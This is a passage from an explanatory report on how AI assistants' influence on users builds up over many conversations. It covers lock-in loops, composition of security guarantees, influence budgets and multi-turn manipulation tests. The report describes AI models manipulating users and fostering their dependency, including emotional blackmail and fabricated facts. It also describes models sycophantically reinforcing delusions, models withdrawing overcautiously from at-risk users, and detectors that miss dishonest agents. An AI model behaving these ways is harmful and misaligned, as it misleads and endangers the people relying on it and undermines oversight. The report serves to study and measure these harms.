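A slant is easier to find in the system than in its users. Suppose an assistant supports one side of a question 55% of the time and the other 45%. An auditor could detect this with about 780 suggestions, which a computer can collect in minutes. Measuring the resulting shift in people might take tens of thousands of participants. But the auditor has to think of the question first, and accidental slants may be on topics that nobody has thought to test.

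Writing assistants may also make people's language more alike. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts with more standard phrases. More uniform wording doesn't have to mean more uniform opinions, and spell-checkers have presumably made spelling more uniform without much harm. The concern is greater if the next model is trained on the uniform text.

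### Users who teach the model that teaches them

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this is already happening with beliefs. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, people learn from the models, and developers train new models on the result. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

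Their formal model has one AI and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each takes a noisy measurement in every round. The AI also sees the users' current estimates and adds them to its own evidence, and each user does the same with the AI's estimate. The AI weights each user's stated confidence by $\lambda_1$, and each user weights the AI's by $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The users don't account for their own estimates already being part of the AI's, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the inflated result.

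Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.1. If every user's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each user's then rises by another 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. The original unit has come back whole. In general, each trip around the loop multiplies it by

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is below 1, the echoes die away, new measurements accumulate, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo of the first few rounds grows exponentially, too fast for new measurements to correct. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the true value. These are the fading and amplifying cases from the start of the report, with a population in place of one user.

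With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, which the researchers regard as a fairly weak condition. But they note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the AI averages its users instead of adding them, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the product is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI's confidence more than their own, which is a much stronger condition.

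"False" here covers any estimate that isn't exactly right. Because the users' errors are independent, the average of 100 first measurements would typically be off by only a tenth of one user's typical error, so the group might lock in a belief that is nearly correct. Lock-in is more dangerous if everyone starts with the same mistake, for instance because they all used the same slanted assistant. Amplification would then prevent later evidence from correcting the mistake.

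Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised what they all believed. In a run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and became almost identical after 200 rounds. However, the agents had instructions on how far to trust the authority, and simulated users are poor stand-ins for real ones. The simulation therefore mainly shows what such a loop could look like.

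The researchers looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. They found sudden and lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after the release of new GPT versions. In some cases variety rose instead, perhaps because people were finding more uses for the models. The drops are consistent with lock-in, but what people ask a chatbot about is only loosely connected to what they believe. A new version can also attract different users or make one kind of task, such as writing code, more popular, and either change could also have caused the drops.

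### When influences cancel

Other influences can reduce the effect of a message. Jones and colleagues explain that reminders to vote usually do less in presidential elections, because campaigns, parties and interest groups are already contacting the few people who might stay at home. Their estimate for the 2012 presidential election was lower than the one for 2010, as this predicts, though the difference could be due to chance. Effects also vary between countries. *Towards a holistic perspective on personal data and the data-driven election paradigm* reports that canvassing raised turnout among students in Beijing, voters in Britain and women in rural Pakistan, while trials in France and Denmark found no clear effect.

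Cambridge Analytica's record in America also suggests that competition and voters' own views limit what a campaign can do. Pham and colleagues recount that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign credited its data-driven tactics for its 2016 victory in Iowa, then gave up psychological profiling after losing South Carolina. They also cite growing evidence that psychological targeting can work, but leave open whether it did in these cases.

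Competition among AI systems could work in the same way. If half of a million users had an assistant that moved them one point towards one party, and the other half had a rival that moved them one point the other way, the net effect would be close to zero. If the split were 60 to 40, it would be 2,000 votes. The net effect therefore depends largely on whether the leading systems lean in different directions. Companies that train on similar text and ratings may well produce assistants with similar slants, in which case switching assistants would not protect anyone.

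In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, sycophancy left average opinion unchanged while individuals grew more certain. A shared slant, by contrast, moves the average but may barely change each person's opinion. A company would therefore miss sycophancy if it monitored only the average, and miss a slant if it looked only for users who had changed a great deal.

Whether opposing influences cancel also depends on which effect we measure. The Internet Research Agency ran pages called "Secured Borders" and "United Muslims of America" at the same time. If they were equally persuasive, they may have left the balance of votes unchanged. But both gave their readers more reason to distrust their fellow citizens, so their effects on trust went in the same direction.

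## Guarantees that do add up: lessons from privacy and information security

In the cases so far, limiting the influence of each exchange has not limited the total influence on one person or on a whole electorate. Computer scientists ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they found that connecting secure machines could produce an insecure system. Their work, and later work on privacy, explains why only some guarantees still hold when the parts are combined.

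### Rules for a message, a log and a whole system

A rule such as "no reply contains a false statement" composes, so a reviewer can enforce it one reply at a time. Other rules can be checked only against the whole log. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. Each step is allowed on its own, so a reviewer has to check the log for a write that came after a read. Clarkson and Schneider call this rule a trace property. A trace is one complete run of a system, such as one person's log, and a system has a trace property if every run it could produce obeys the rule.

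We can't check some rules even with a complete log of a run. One is non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for computers that handle secrets. It requires that nothing done by users with high clearance affects what users with low clearance see. If a low-clearance user gets an error message, we can't tell from the log whether a secret command caused it. We would have to compare this run with one without that command. Non-interference is therefore a property of the whole set of possible runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty.

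The condition that Ruth's final view not depend on the system's aim has the same form, with that aim in place of the secret commands. Checking it requires a second log, in which the same Ruth talks to an assistant without that aim. Klenk's test for manipulation also depends on what an influencer would have done in other circumstances, so a reviewer can't apply it by reading Ruth's log.

Clarkson and Schneider give a small example of a leak that checks on single runs miss. A program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nobody can predict which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so the second obeys every trace property that the first obeys, yet it reveals the secret every time.

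Chandra's factual sycophantic bot is related to the impartial bot in the same way, since any log it produces could also have come from the impartial one. A rule about single logs therefore can't catch it if the impartial bot always obeys that rule. Similarly, the guarantee can fail when a company updates a chatbot, even if the new version only chooses differently among replies that reviewers have already approved.

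One long log can sometimes substitute for many. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) gives the example of average response time, which over one long run approximates the average over all runs. Similarly, a long enough log gives statistical evidence of sycophancy.

### Secure machines that leak when connected

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that a system built from secure components can leak. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, give a simple version in which a machine counts as secure if nothing an uncleared user sees lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

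Machine A receives secret messages and can also send them at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. This reveals no secrets, because "odd" could mean that A received one message and sent none, received two and sent one, or received none and sent one. Machine B works the same way, but receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it.

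When the two machines are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and A also sends its "stop" to B. Every message between the two adds one to both counts, so their announcements can differ only if a secret message came from outside.

| Messages between A and B | Secret messages from outside | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | even | even |
| 5 | none | odd | odd |
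| 4 | one, to A | odd | even |
| 5 | one, to A | even | odd |

An uncleared user who hears "odd" from one machine and "even" from the other now knows that a secret message arrived. Each machine's own messages used to hide its inputs, but they no longer do once the machines are connected, because each machine now counts the other's messages.

McLean measured a leak of this kind, using a different pair of machines that McCullough had devised. Each machine answers every secret message it receives. When a public signal tells it to stop, it may announce that it has nothing to cancel, but only if it has no unanswered message. A very fast machine on its own never has one, so it makes the announcement half of the time whatever secret messages arrive, and leaks nothing. When two such machines send their answers to each other, a single secret message from outside bounces between them forever. One of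 them then always has an unanswered message, so they never both make the announcement. Without the message, both make it 25% of the time. Someone who can let secret messages in or block them can therefore send information to an uncleared accomplice. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per signal.

McLean also found that machines generally keep their security properties when they run side by side or in a chain, where one feeds the next. Those properties can be lost when the second machine also sends something back to the first. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connecting machines without feedback preserves non-interference, and they found a way of connecting machines with feedback that also preserves it.

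Every conversation with a chatbot is a loop of this kind. McLean's theorems don't apply directly, because a person is not a certified machine. But they suggest that testing an assistant alone, or testing a person's reaction to fixed messages, leaves out the arrangement in which guarantees most often fail.

Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, explain how a stricter requirement on each machine can solve the problem of guarantees that don't compose. A secret message followed immediately by a public one must have the same effect on later public behaviour as the public message alone. Machine B breaks this rule because one secret message just before "stop" flips its announcement. A machine is "restrictive" if it obeys the rule in every state it can reach and meets some technical conditions. Connecting restrictive machines always produces another restrictive machine, even with feedback.

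### Two safe agents and one joint dependency

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose one agent can read patients' medical records and another can send email to anyone. Neither can leak a record by itself, but together they can.

Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden one, $f$, and a single joint dependency, by which whoever has both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can reach $f$. An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe, but an agent or team with both is not. The example can't be any smaller, because if every dependency had just one prerequisite, any capability the team could reach would already be within reach of some member.

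Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint dependencies are. They appeared in 47.4% of the records from one benchmark and 36.5% from the other, or 42.6% overall. On real records with delays between steps, a standard planner started a step before all its prerequisites were ready in 38.2% of the cases with a joint dependency. An automated rule identified the dependencies in the first benchmark, and two people checked a 10% sample. Spera lists replications on two more benchmarks as "pending". The figures show that tools often depend on each other, but they don't show that combinations of tools are often dangerous.

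Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians and researchers on concurrent systems already knew that safe sets can combine into unsafe ones, and security engineers have spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions. Spera claims novelty for applying the idea to AI agents and for methods of checking them. Spera works for Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there is a commercial interest in persuading developers that checking components separately is not enough. This interest doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can verify in a minute, but it is a reason to wait for the replications.

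The proposed check lists the smallest dangerous combinations in advance, then tests whether a team's combined capabilities include any of them. This could help with conversations in which two true remarks mislead only together. For example, an assistant might tell Ruth in March that her mother has changed her will, and in June that her sister visited their mother's solicitor that spring. But somebody would have to know the dangerous combinations beforehand, and Ruth's 1,100 replies contain 604,450 pairs and about 221 million groups of three. Capabilities in Spera's model are also either present or absent, while influence comes in degrees, so we need a theorem about quantities to cover small effects that build up.

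### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers have such a theorem. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from the results of a computation on a database. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. A randomised program $M$ satisfies it with limit $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

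$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, including the person's record makes any result at most about 1% more likely, so a result can't change an observer's odds on any guess about that record by more than about 1%. The definition compares two runs, one on the database with the record and one on the database without it, so it resembles a hyperproperty, and nobody can verify it by looking at a published result.

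Noisy answers are a simple way to achieve differential privacy. Answering a yes-or-no question truthfully 50.25% of the time, and lying otherwise, gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01, since 50.25 divided by 49.75 is about 1.01.

Under the basic composition rule, $k$ results with a limit of $\varepsilon$ each have a total limit of $k\varepsilon$. The probability of a whole sequence of results is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each of these probabilities changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ between the two databases, so their product changes by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The rule holds even if someone chooses each new question after seeing the earlier answers, because the limit applies to every question whatever came before. Restrictiveness holds under feedback for much the same reason.

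The basic rule assumes that every result leaks as much as it can in the same direction. With noisy answers, some results point towards the truth and others away from it, and most of this cancels. The advanced composition rule takes advantage of the cancellation. Except with a small failure probability $\delta$, the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

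The first part allows for bad luck and grows only with the square root of $k$. The second part covers the small average leak in each step. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the failure probability is one in a million.

| Steps | Total by the basic rule | Total by the advanced rule | Largest change in odds (advanced rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.7-fold |
| 1,100 | 11 | 1.9 | 6.4-fold |
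| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 | about 520-fold |

After 10,000 steps, the basic total of 100 would allow the odds to change by a factor with 44 digits, which is too large to be a useful limit. The advanced rule lowers the limit to a 520-fold change, but that could still take an observer from 1% to 84% sure that someone had a certain illness. At three exchanges a day, it takes nine years to reach 10,000 steps, but someone who sees 250 posts a day, like the participants in the Facebook experiment, gets there in 40 days.

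If the person with the noisy answers replied to the same question 10,000 times, the answers would typically change an observer's odds by a factor of only about 1.6. But a guarantee has to cover unlucky people as well, and a promise that the odds won't change by more than 520-fold protects hardly anyone. The theorem gives the correct total, which shows that a limit of 0.01 per step was far too loose for 10,000 steps.

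### A budget for influence

Privacy engineers therefore often start by setting a limit on total privacy loss. *Bayesian inference under differential privacy* (2012) describes how a system can have an overall privacy budget. Each answer uses part of the budget, and the system must stop answering when it runs out, so someone has to decide how to divide it among the answers. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) divides such a budget within a language-model agent's conversation, giving larger shares to the private values that affect the result most.

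An influence budget would run in the opposite direction, limiting what a system does to a person instead of what it reveals about one. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant also had a version that was identical except that it did not favour remarks that bring her back. We could require that, for any conversation so far and any set $R$ of possible replies,

$$\Pr[\text{reply in } R \text{ with the aim}] \le e^{b}\,\Pr[\text{reply in } R \text{ without it}]$$

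and the same with the two versions swapped. This is non-interference with a tolerance $b$, which is the cost of one exchange. Both composition rules then apply. The aim can affect Ruth only through the replies, so it can't change the probability of anything that happens to her by more than the total allows.

Suppose 5% of people in Ruth's position would leave their jobs within a year if they used the version without the aim. With a $b$ of 0.01 and 1,100 replies, the advanced rule allows the aim to raise that to as much as 32%. To keep the aim from more than doubling the 5%, $b$ would have to be about 0.0039. An assistant choosing between two equally good remarks could then pick the one about Ruth's grievances at most 50.2% of the time, instead of 50%. An always-sycophantic factual bot would break even the looser limit of 0.01 in the first round, because it changes the odds of some replies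 more than twofold once the user has voiced an opinion.

Good advice doesn't use up this kind of budget. If the version without the aim would have been just as likely to give Ruth the same argument, the argument doesn't count against the budget, however much it changes her mind. A cap on how far her beliefs may move would limit sound arguments and tricks alike.

A suitable comparison version is hard to get. A company can switch off a ranking rule it set, but nobody can simply switch off an aim that a model picked up in training on users' approval. The budget also doesn't count any slant that the two versions share, so it would miss a political slant that both got from the training text. It therefore needs a neutral baseline as much as the recommender studies did.

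Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget centered on the person instead. Their model tracks someone's beliefs and preferences over a whole trajectory, and the system has to improve the person's well-being within limits. These include a limit on total influence, a cap on each step, and a limit on the total conflict, over the trajectory, between what the person wants now and what they value in the long run.

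Kanwal and Tran allow later conflict to count for less than earlier conflict. If each exchange counted 1% less than the one before, Ruth's 1,100th would count about 1/60,000 as much as her first, and the limit would in effect cover only the first few hundred exchanges. The discount is optional, and a limit meant to catch slow change should omit it. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch, and it depends on quantities that nobody observes directly.

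### What is missing

To record how far an exchange moved Ruth, a company would need to know what she believed before and after it. Experimenters usually ask people to rate a belief from 0 to 100. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who talked with a manipulative agent moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal, with a standard deviation of 25. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about one person in six would have moved more than 40 points towards the goal, and about a quarter would have moved away from it. Some of that spread is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. A record that used the average shift for everyone would be wrong about most people.

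Frequent questions about Ruth's sister could also change how Ruth feels about her. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them.

The budget also needs an upper bound on how much one exchange can influence anyone, in any state of mind. Privacy engineers can prove a bound like this because they add the noise themselves and know how much they added. For influence, we have only estimates. Akbulut and colleagues report belief change as an odds ratio between people who talked to the AI and people who read a static card. Odds are the right unit for this kind of budget, but the ratio describes a whole group, and the budget has to cover the person most affected.

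Predicting the effect on individuals is harder. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested language models on predicting how far people's beliefs had moved in 1,035 conversations. The predictions' correlation with the real shifts was only 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for 9% to 25% of the variation, and they were systematically miscalibrated. In the amplifying case, even a perfect measurement of the first exchanges would not limit how large the effect of the hundredth could be.

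Influence is easier to budget than privacy in one respect, because an effect on someone's opinion may fade and restore part of the budget, while a disclosed secret stays disclosed. With a total limit of 1 and an effect that fades by 5% a day, a system could use 0.05 every day indefinitely. If nothing faded, the same daily use would exhaust the budget in 20 days. A company would have to know the rate of fading before relying on it, and the field experiments on feeds leave that rate uncertain.

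The ledger also has to cover every service that Ruth uses. If three services are each allowed to double the chance that she does something, together they can raise it eightfold. The composition rules can handle this, but only if somebody adds up the three budgets. Differential privacy has the same gap when several organisations publish results about the same people.

A shared ledger would close the gap but reduce Ruth's privacy. It would record which subjects had influenced her, by how much and when, which would help anyone who wanted to manipulate her. If the ledger were tied to her rather than to an account, every service would also have to identify her, including those she now uses anonymously.

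A database that has used up its privacy budget can refuse to answer, but an assistant that went silent while Ruth was in trouble could do more harm than the influence it was avoiding. It could instead switch to the version without the aim, whose replies use none of the budget, but then the company would need a good reason for not giving her that version from the start.

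## Checking whole conversations instead of single replies

To run an influence budget, a company would have to know how much its assistant had influenced each user, and nobody can measure that yet. Companies and researchers have started with the easier task of checking more than one reply at a time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a feature called safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs that someone may hurt themselves or another person, a model trained for the task writes a short factual note about those signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. If a man talks about suicide on Monday and asks in a new chat on Thursday how strong some tablets are, the second question looks ordinary by itself. With the note, ChatGPT can leave out dangerous details and direct him to help. OpenAI keeps the notes for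 a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. Without them, ChatGPT can be like the amnesiac self-torturer, who judges each step without knowing about the earlier ones.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one long conversation. It tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply. The table shows how much that rate improved.

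| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves. A rise from 20% to 30% is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%. If the figures are relative rises like these, the share of safe replies in the 50% case was at most two thirds before the change, because it can't be above 100% now. These were internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails with ordinary users.

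The notes wouldn't help Ruth, because she never mentions harming anyone and so nothing would prompt ChatGPT to write one. They also record signs of danger in the user, but the problem in Ruth's log is how the assistant chooses its remarks. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biological or cyber risks, but it doesn't mention influence by ChatGPT itself.

### Testing for manipulation over several turns

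The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues do test the system's own influence. Participants first rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. For half of this second group, the researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table gives the share of participants starting on the opposite side who switched, calculated from the paper's counts.

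| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, talking to Gemini changed more people's minds than the cards did, but on health it did so only when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate. In the policy conversations, that instruction raised the share of replies with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3% but barely changed how many people switched. At least three in ten people switched after seeing only one-sided cards, which means much of the switching didn't require a conversation. Each person had only one conversation and answered the final questions right after it.

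*CogManip* covers more conversations but involves no human users. It tests 13 models on the same 1,000 situations, such as a difficult purchase or a career decision. GPT-4o plays the user in each four-turn conversation, then scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranks beside them on a public leaderboard of general ability, which suggests that capable models don't have to be manipulative.

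Fabricated facts and false claims of authority were most common in the middle of conversations, while emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent came mainly towards the end. A test of opening replies would miss most of these tactics. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to push for a particular outcome or keep the user talking, its score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.7 points. The same kind of instruction had almost no effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4.

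Some of the total score may not measure manipulation. One of the most common tactics was "strategic sandbagging", roughly feigned weakness, and simulated users tended to resist better where it appeared more often. Scores for this tactic and three others rose when the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. The paper suggests the model may simply have become more cautious in its wording.

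*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) describes a small hackathon project in which assistants were told to steer simulated users towards bad decisions. When the assistants could plan ahead, users accepted the bad advice without further discussion in 15% of cases, and after one more turn in 36%. A detector that had to answer yes or no almost never flagged an honest assistant, but it missed 73% of the dishonest ones. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 instead, and even low scores counted as a flag, it missed 20%.

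### Replaying the slide into delusion

Other tests simulate a user who is losing touch with reality. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on sixteen scripted conversations of twelve turns each. In each conversation, the user begins with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion, and finally asks for help acting on it. Half of the conversations state the delusion and the plan openly, and the other half hide them behind plausible requests. In 51 of the 128 runs (39.8%), the model never suggested professional or other support. Models did worse when the user disguised the plan.

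In these conversations the user's lines are fixed, so a good reply can't change what the user says next. Spiral-Bench, by Sam Paech, simulates a user who can react to the replies. According to The Decoder, the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns. In August 2025 GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

Newer models seem to do better. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit, tested models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

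*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 589 stretches of real conversation logs from 18 of the people in the earlier study of delusional spirals. A model reads a stretch up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which another model then judges. Each test uses the original log, so the model's own replies never affect the rest of the conversation. The results therefore show how a model behaves in a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the conversation would have gone wrong with that model in the first place.

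Most of the stretches were about 20 messages long. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before them, the model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of this increase could come from the model imitating bad replies already in the log, so the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Length still seemed to have an effect of its own after that adjustment, with 100 extra messages raising the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowering the rate at which models discouraged harm by about 4 points.

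The test also shows that results depend heavily on the setting. GPT-4o gave delusional replies in 50.3% of the replays, compared with 86.2% in the original logs, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some gap was expected, because the researchers had picked conversations in which something harmful happened. Moore and colleagues add that the replays lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other chats, so they may make real products look safer than they are. Testers usually reach a model through the API, a channel meant for software, while most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two settings in 56 conversations of 20 turns and found that the same models behaved very differently in each.

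### How well simulated users stand in for people

*SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people, especially if they have varied and realistic profiles. Researchers also have an ethical reason to use them, since nobody should drive a real person towards a delusion to test a chatbot.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and they gave more positive feedback than people did. As a result, the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with real users.

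Those tasks had nothing to do with manipulation. In a test of manipulation, an unrealistic simulated user could distort the results in either direction. One that is too cooperative may give in too easily and make a system look more dangerous than it is. But a simulated user also doesn't lose sleep, quarrel with family or come back the next evening because the flattery felt good, so the test may miss these effects and make a system look safer than it is. In *PRISM-X*, the loop of mutual sycophancy disappeared when models replaced the people.

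Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both kinds of user.

| Gemini's instructions | Replies with manipulative cues, real people | Replies with manipulative cues, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Also told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The simulated conversations had more than twice the rate of manipulative cues in both rows, but the order of the rows is the same. So simulated users may be adequate for comparing two versions of a system but misleading about how often something happens. Even comparisons can depend on the character the simulator plays. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly with Spiral-Bench's seeker and quite well with a different set of simulated people.

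The judges are models too. The one in the Gemini experiments was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on difficult cases. Slight influence matters most in a case like Ruth's, and most examples of it are likely to be difficult to judge.

### What a clean result can rule out

The calculations in this part are not from any of the studies. They assume realistic test users and judges that never make mistakes, so they show the best that testing can do.

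Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failure. If the true rate of failure is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 0.03%. On a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, that rate would mean 360,000 people a week if each user had one such conversation. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't show that. The limit falls to about 72,000 people with 50,000 failure-free conversations, and to 1,200 with about 3 million.

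Companies have far more real conversations than test ones. For one study, Anthropic sampled 4,459,238 conversations with Claude from two weeks in April 2025. If none of them contained a given failure, the upper limit on its rate would be less than one in a million. But the automated judge would need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, people would have to read about 4,500 conversations that contained no failure. The random sample would also contain few or no other conversations by the same person, so it couldn't reveal a gradual change in anyone.

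Tiny effects are also hard to detect because they require very large experiments. Detecting a difference between two groups at the usual statistical standards takes about $15.7/d^2$ people in each group, where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000. The Gemini experiments had about 1,100 people per group for each topic, enough to detect an effect of about 0.12.

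An effect of 0.01 standard deviations from one conversation may be too small to matter, but a person who has one such conversation every day could be 0.3 standard deviations from where they started after a month. Letting the effect build up before measuring it may also make the experiment cheaper.

| Experiment | Effect at the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.01 | 157,000 |
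| Daily for 30 days, half of the effect fades each week | 0.10 | 1,550 |
| Daily for 30 days, nothing fades | 0.30 | 174 |

A month-long trial with 1,550 people per group would therefore probably detect an effect that a single-session trial with 10,000 per group would probably miss. If the researchers questioned everyone again a month after the conversations stopped, they could also learn whether the effect had faded. The four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI shows that people will take part for that long.

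The figures are for a case where every conversation pushes in the same direction and the comparison group uses the same assistant without its lean. Sycophancy can leave the average unchanged, so the researchers would have to measure how far each person had moved towards the side they already favoured.

A month-long trial still wouldn't find rare disasters. If a reaction occurs in one user in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 people using the assistant to have a 95% chance of including even one person who has it. Trials and searches for rare failures need different designs, and a company that has done one well may know very little about the other.

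### The cost of remembering

Checking a trajectory requires keeping a record of it, and the people who most need such checks are often telling a chatbot things they haven't told anyone else.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation, the surrounding conversations and any relevant pattern over time. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. If a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without sharing the conversations. OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules.

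Many people would accept this to prevent a killing. It is harder to justify for slow influence, because a change in someone's opinions isn't an emergency and the record would have to cover everybody. To notice that Ruth had grown more bitter about her sister, a company would have to track her feelings about her family. Users who knew about the record might also stop mentioning the things a safety check looks for.

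Stored notes can also make the effects of a false alarm last. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates, and a detector flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. If a novelist asks about a character's overdose and the system forgets the conversation, the mistake leads to one overcautious reply. If the system writes a note, replies in later conversations may be overcautious too. And if the 1% chance were independent each week, about 41% of people who were never at risk would get at least one false flag within a year. OpenAI rated its summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy on average, which doesn't show how many contain a serious error. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats, but few people in such a test would have a mistaken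 note.

Growing caution over a conversation can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, seemed to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors. Someone who is finally talking about suicide may take this withdrawal as another rejection. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* therefore advises researchers to count needless refusals as failures, as well as harmful replies.

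Privacy also limits who can do the checking. Moore and colleagues could remove identifying details by hand from stretches of 20 messages, but they couldn't do so reliably with hundreds of extra messages, and they did not release that data. So the logs most useful for studying gradual change are the hardest to share, and outsiders depend on the company or on people willing to hand over their conversations.

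A company can avoid some of this by examining its system instead of its users. It can pool many people's conversations, with names removed, and check whether the assistant picks remarks about grievances more often than an assistant without its lean would. That could reveal the lean in Ruth's assistant without anyone monitoring Ruth, but it wouldn't show how much the lean had changed her. To find that out without being monitored, she could give her own log to a different chatbot and ask what it noticed, much as Allan Brooks did with Gemini. This would work only if she became suspicious first and the second chatbot didn't just agree with whatever she said.
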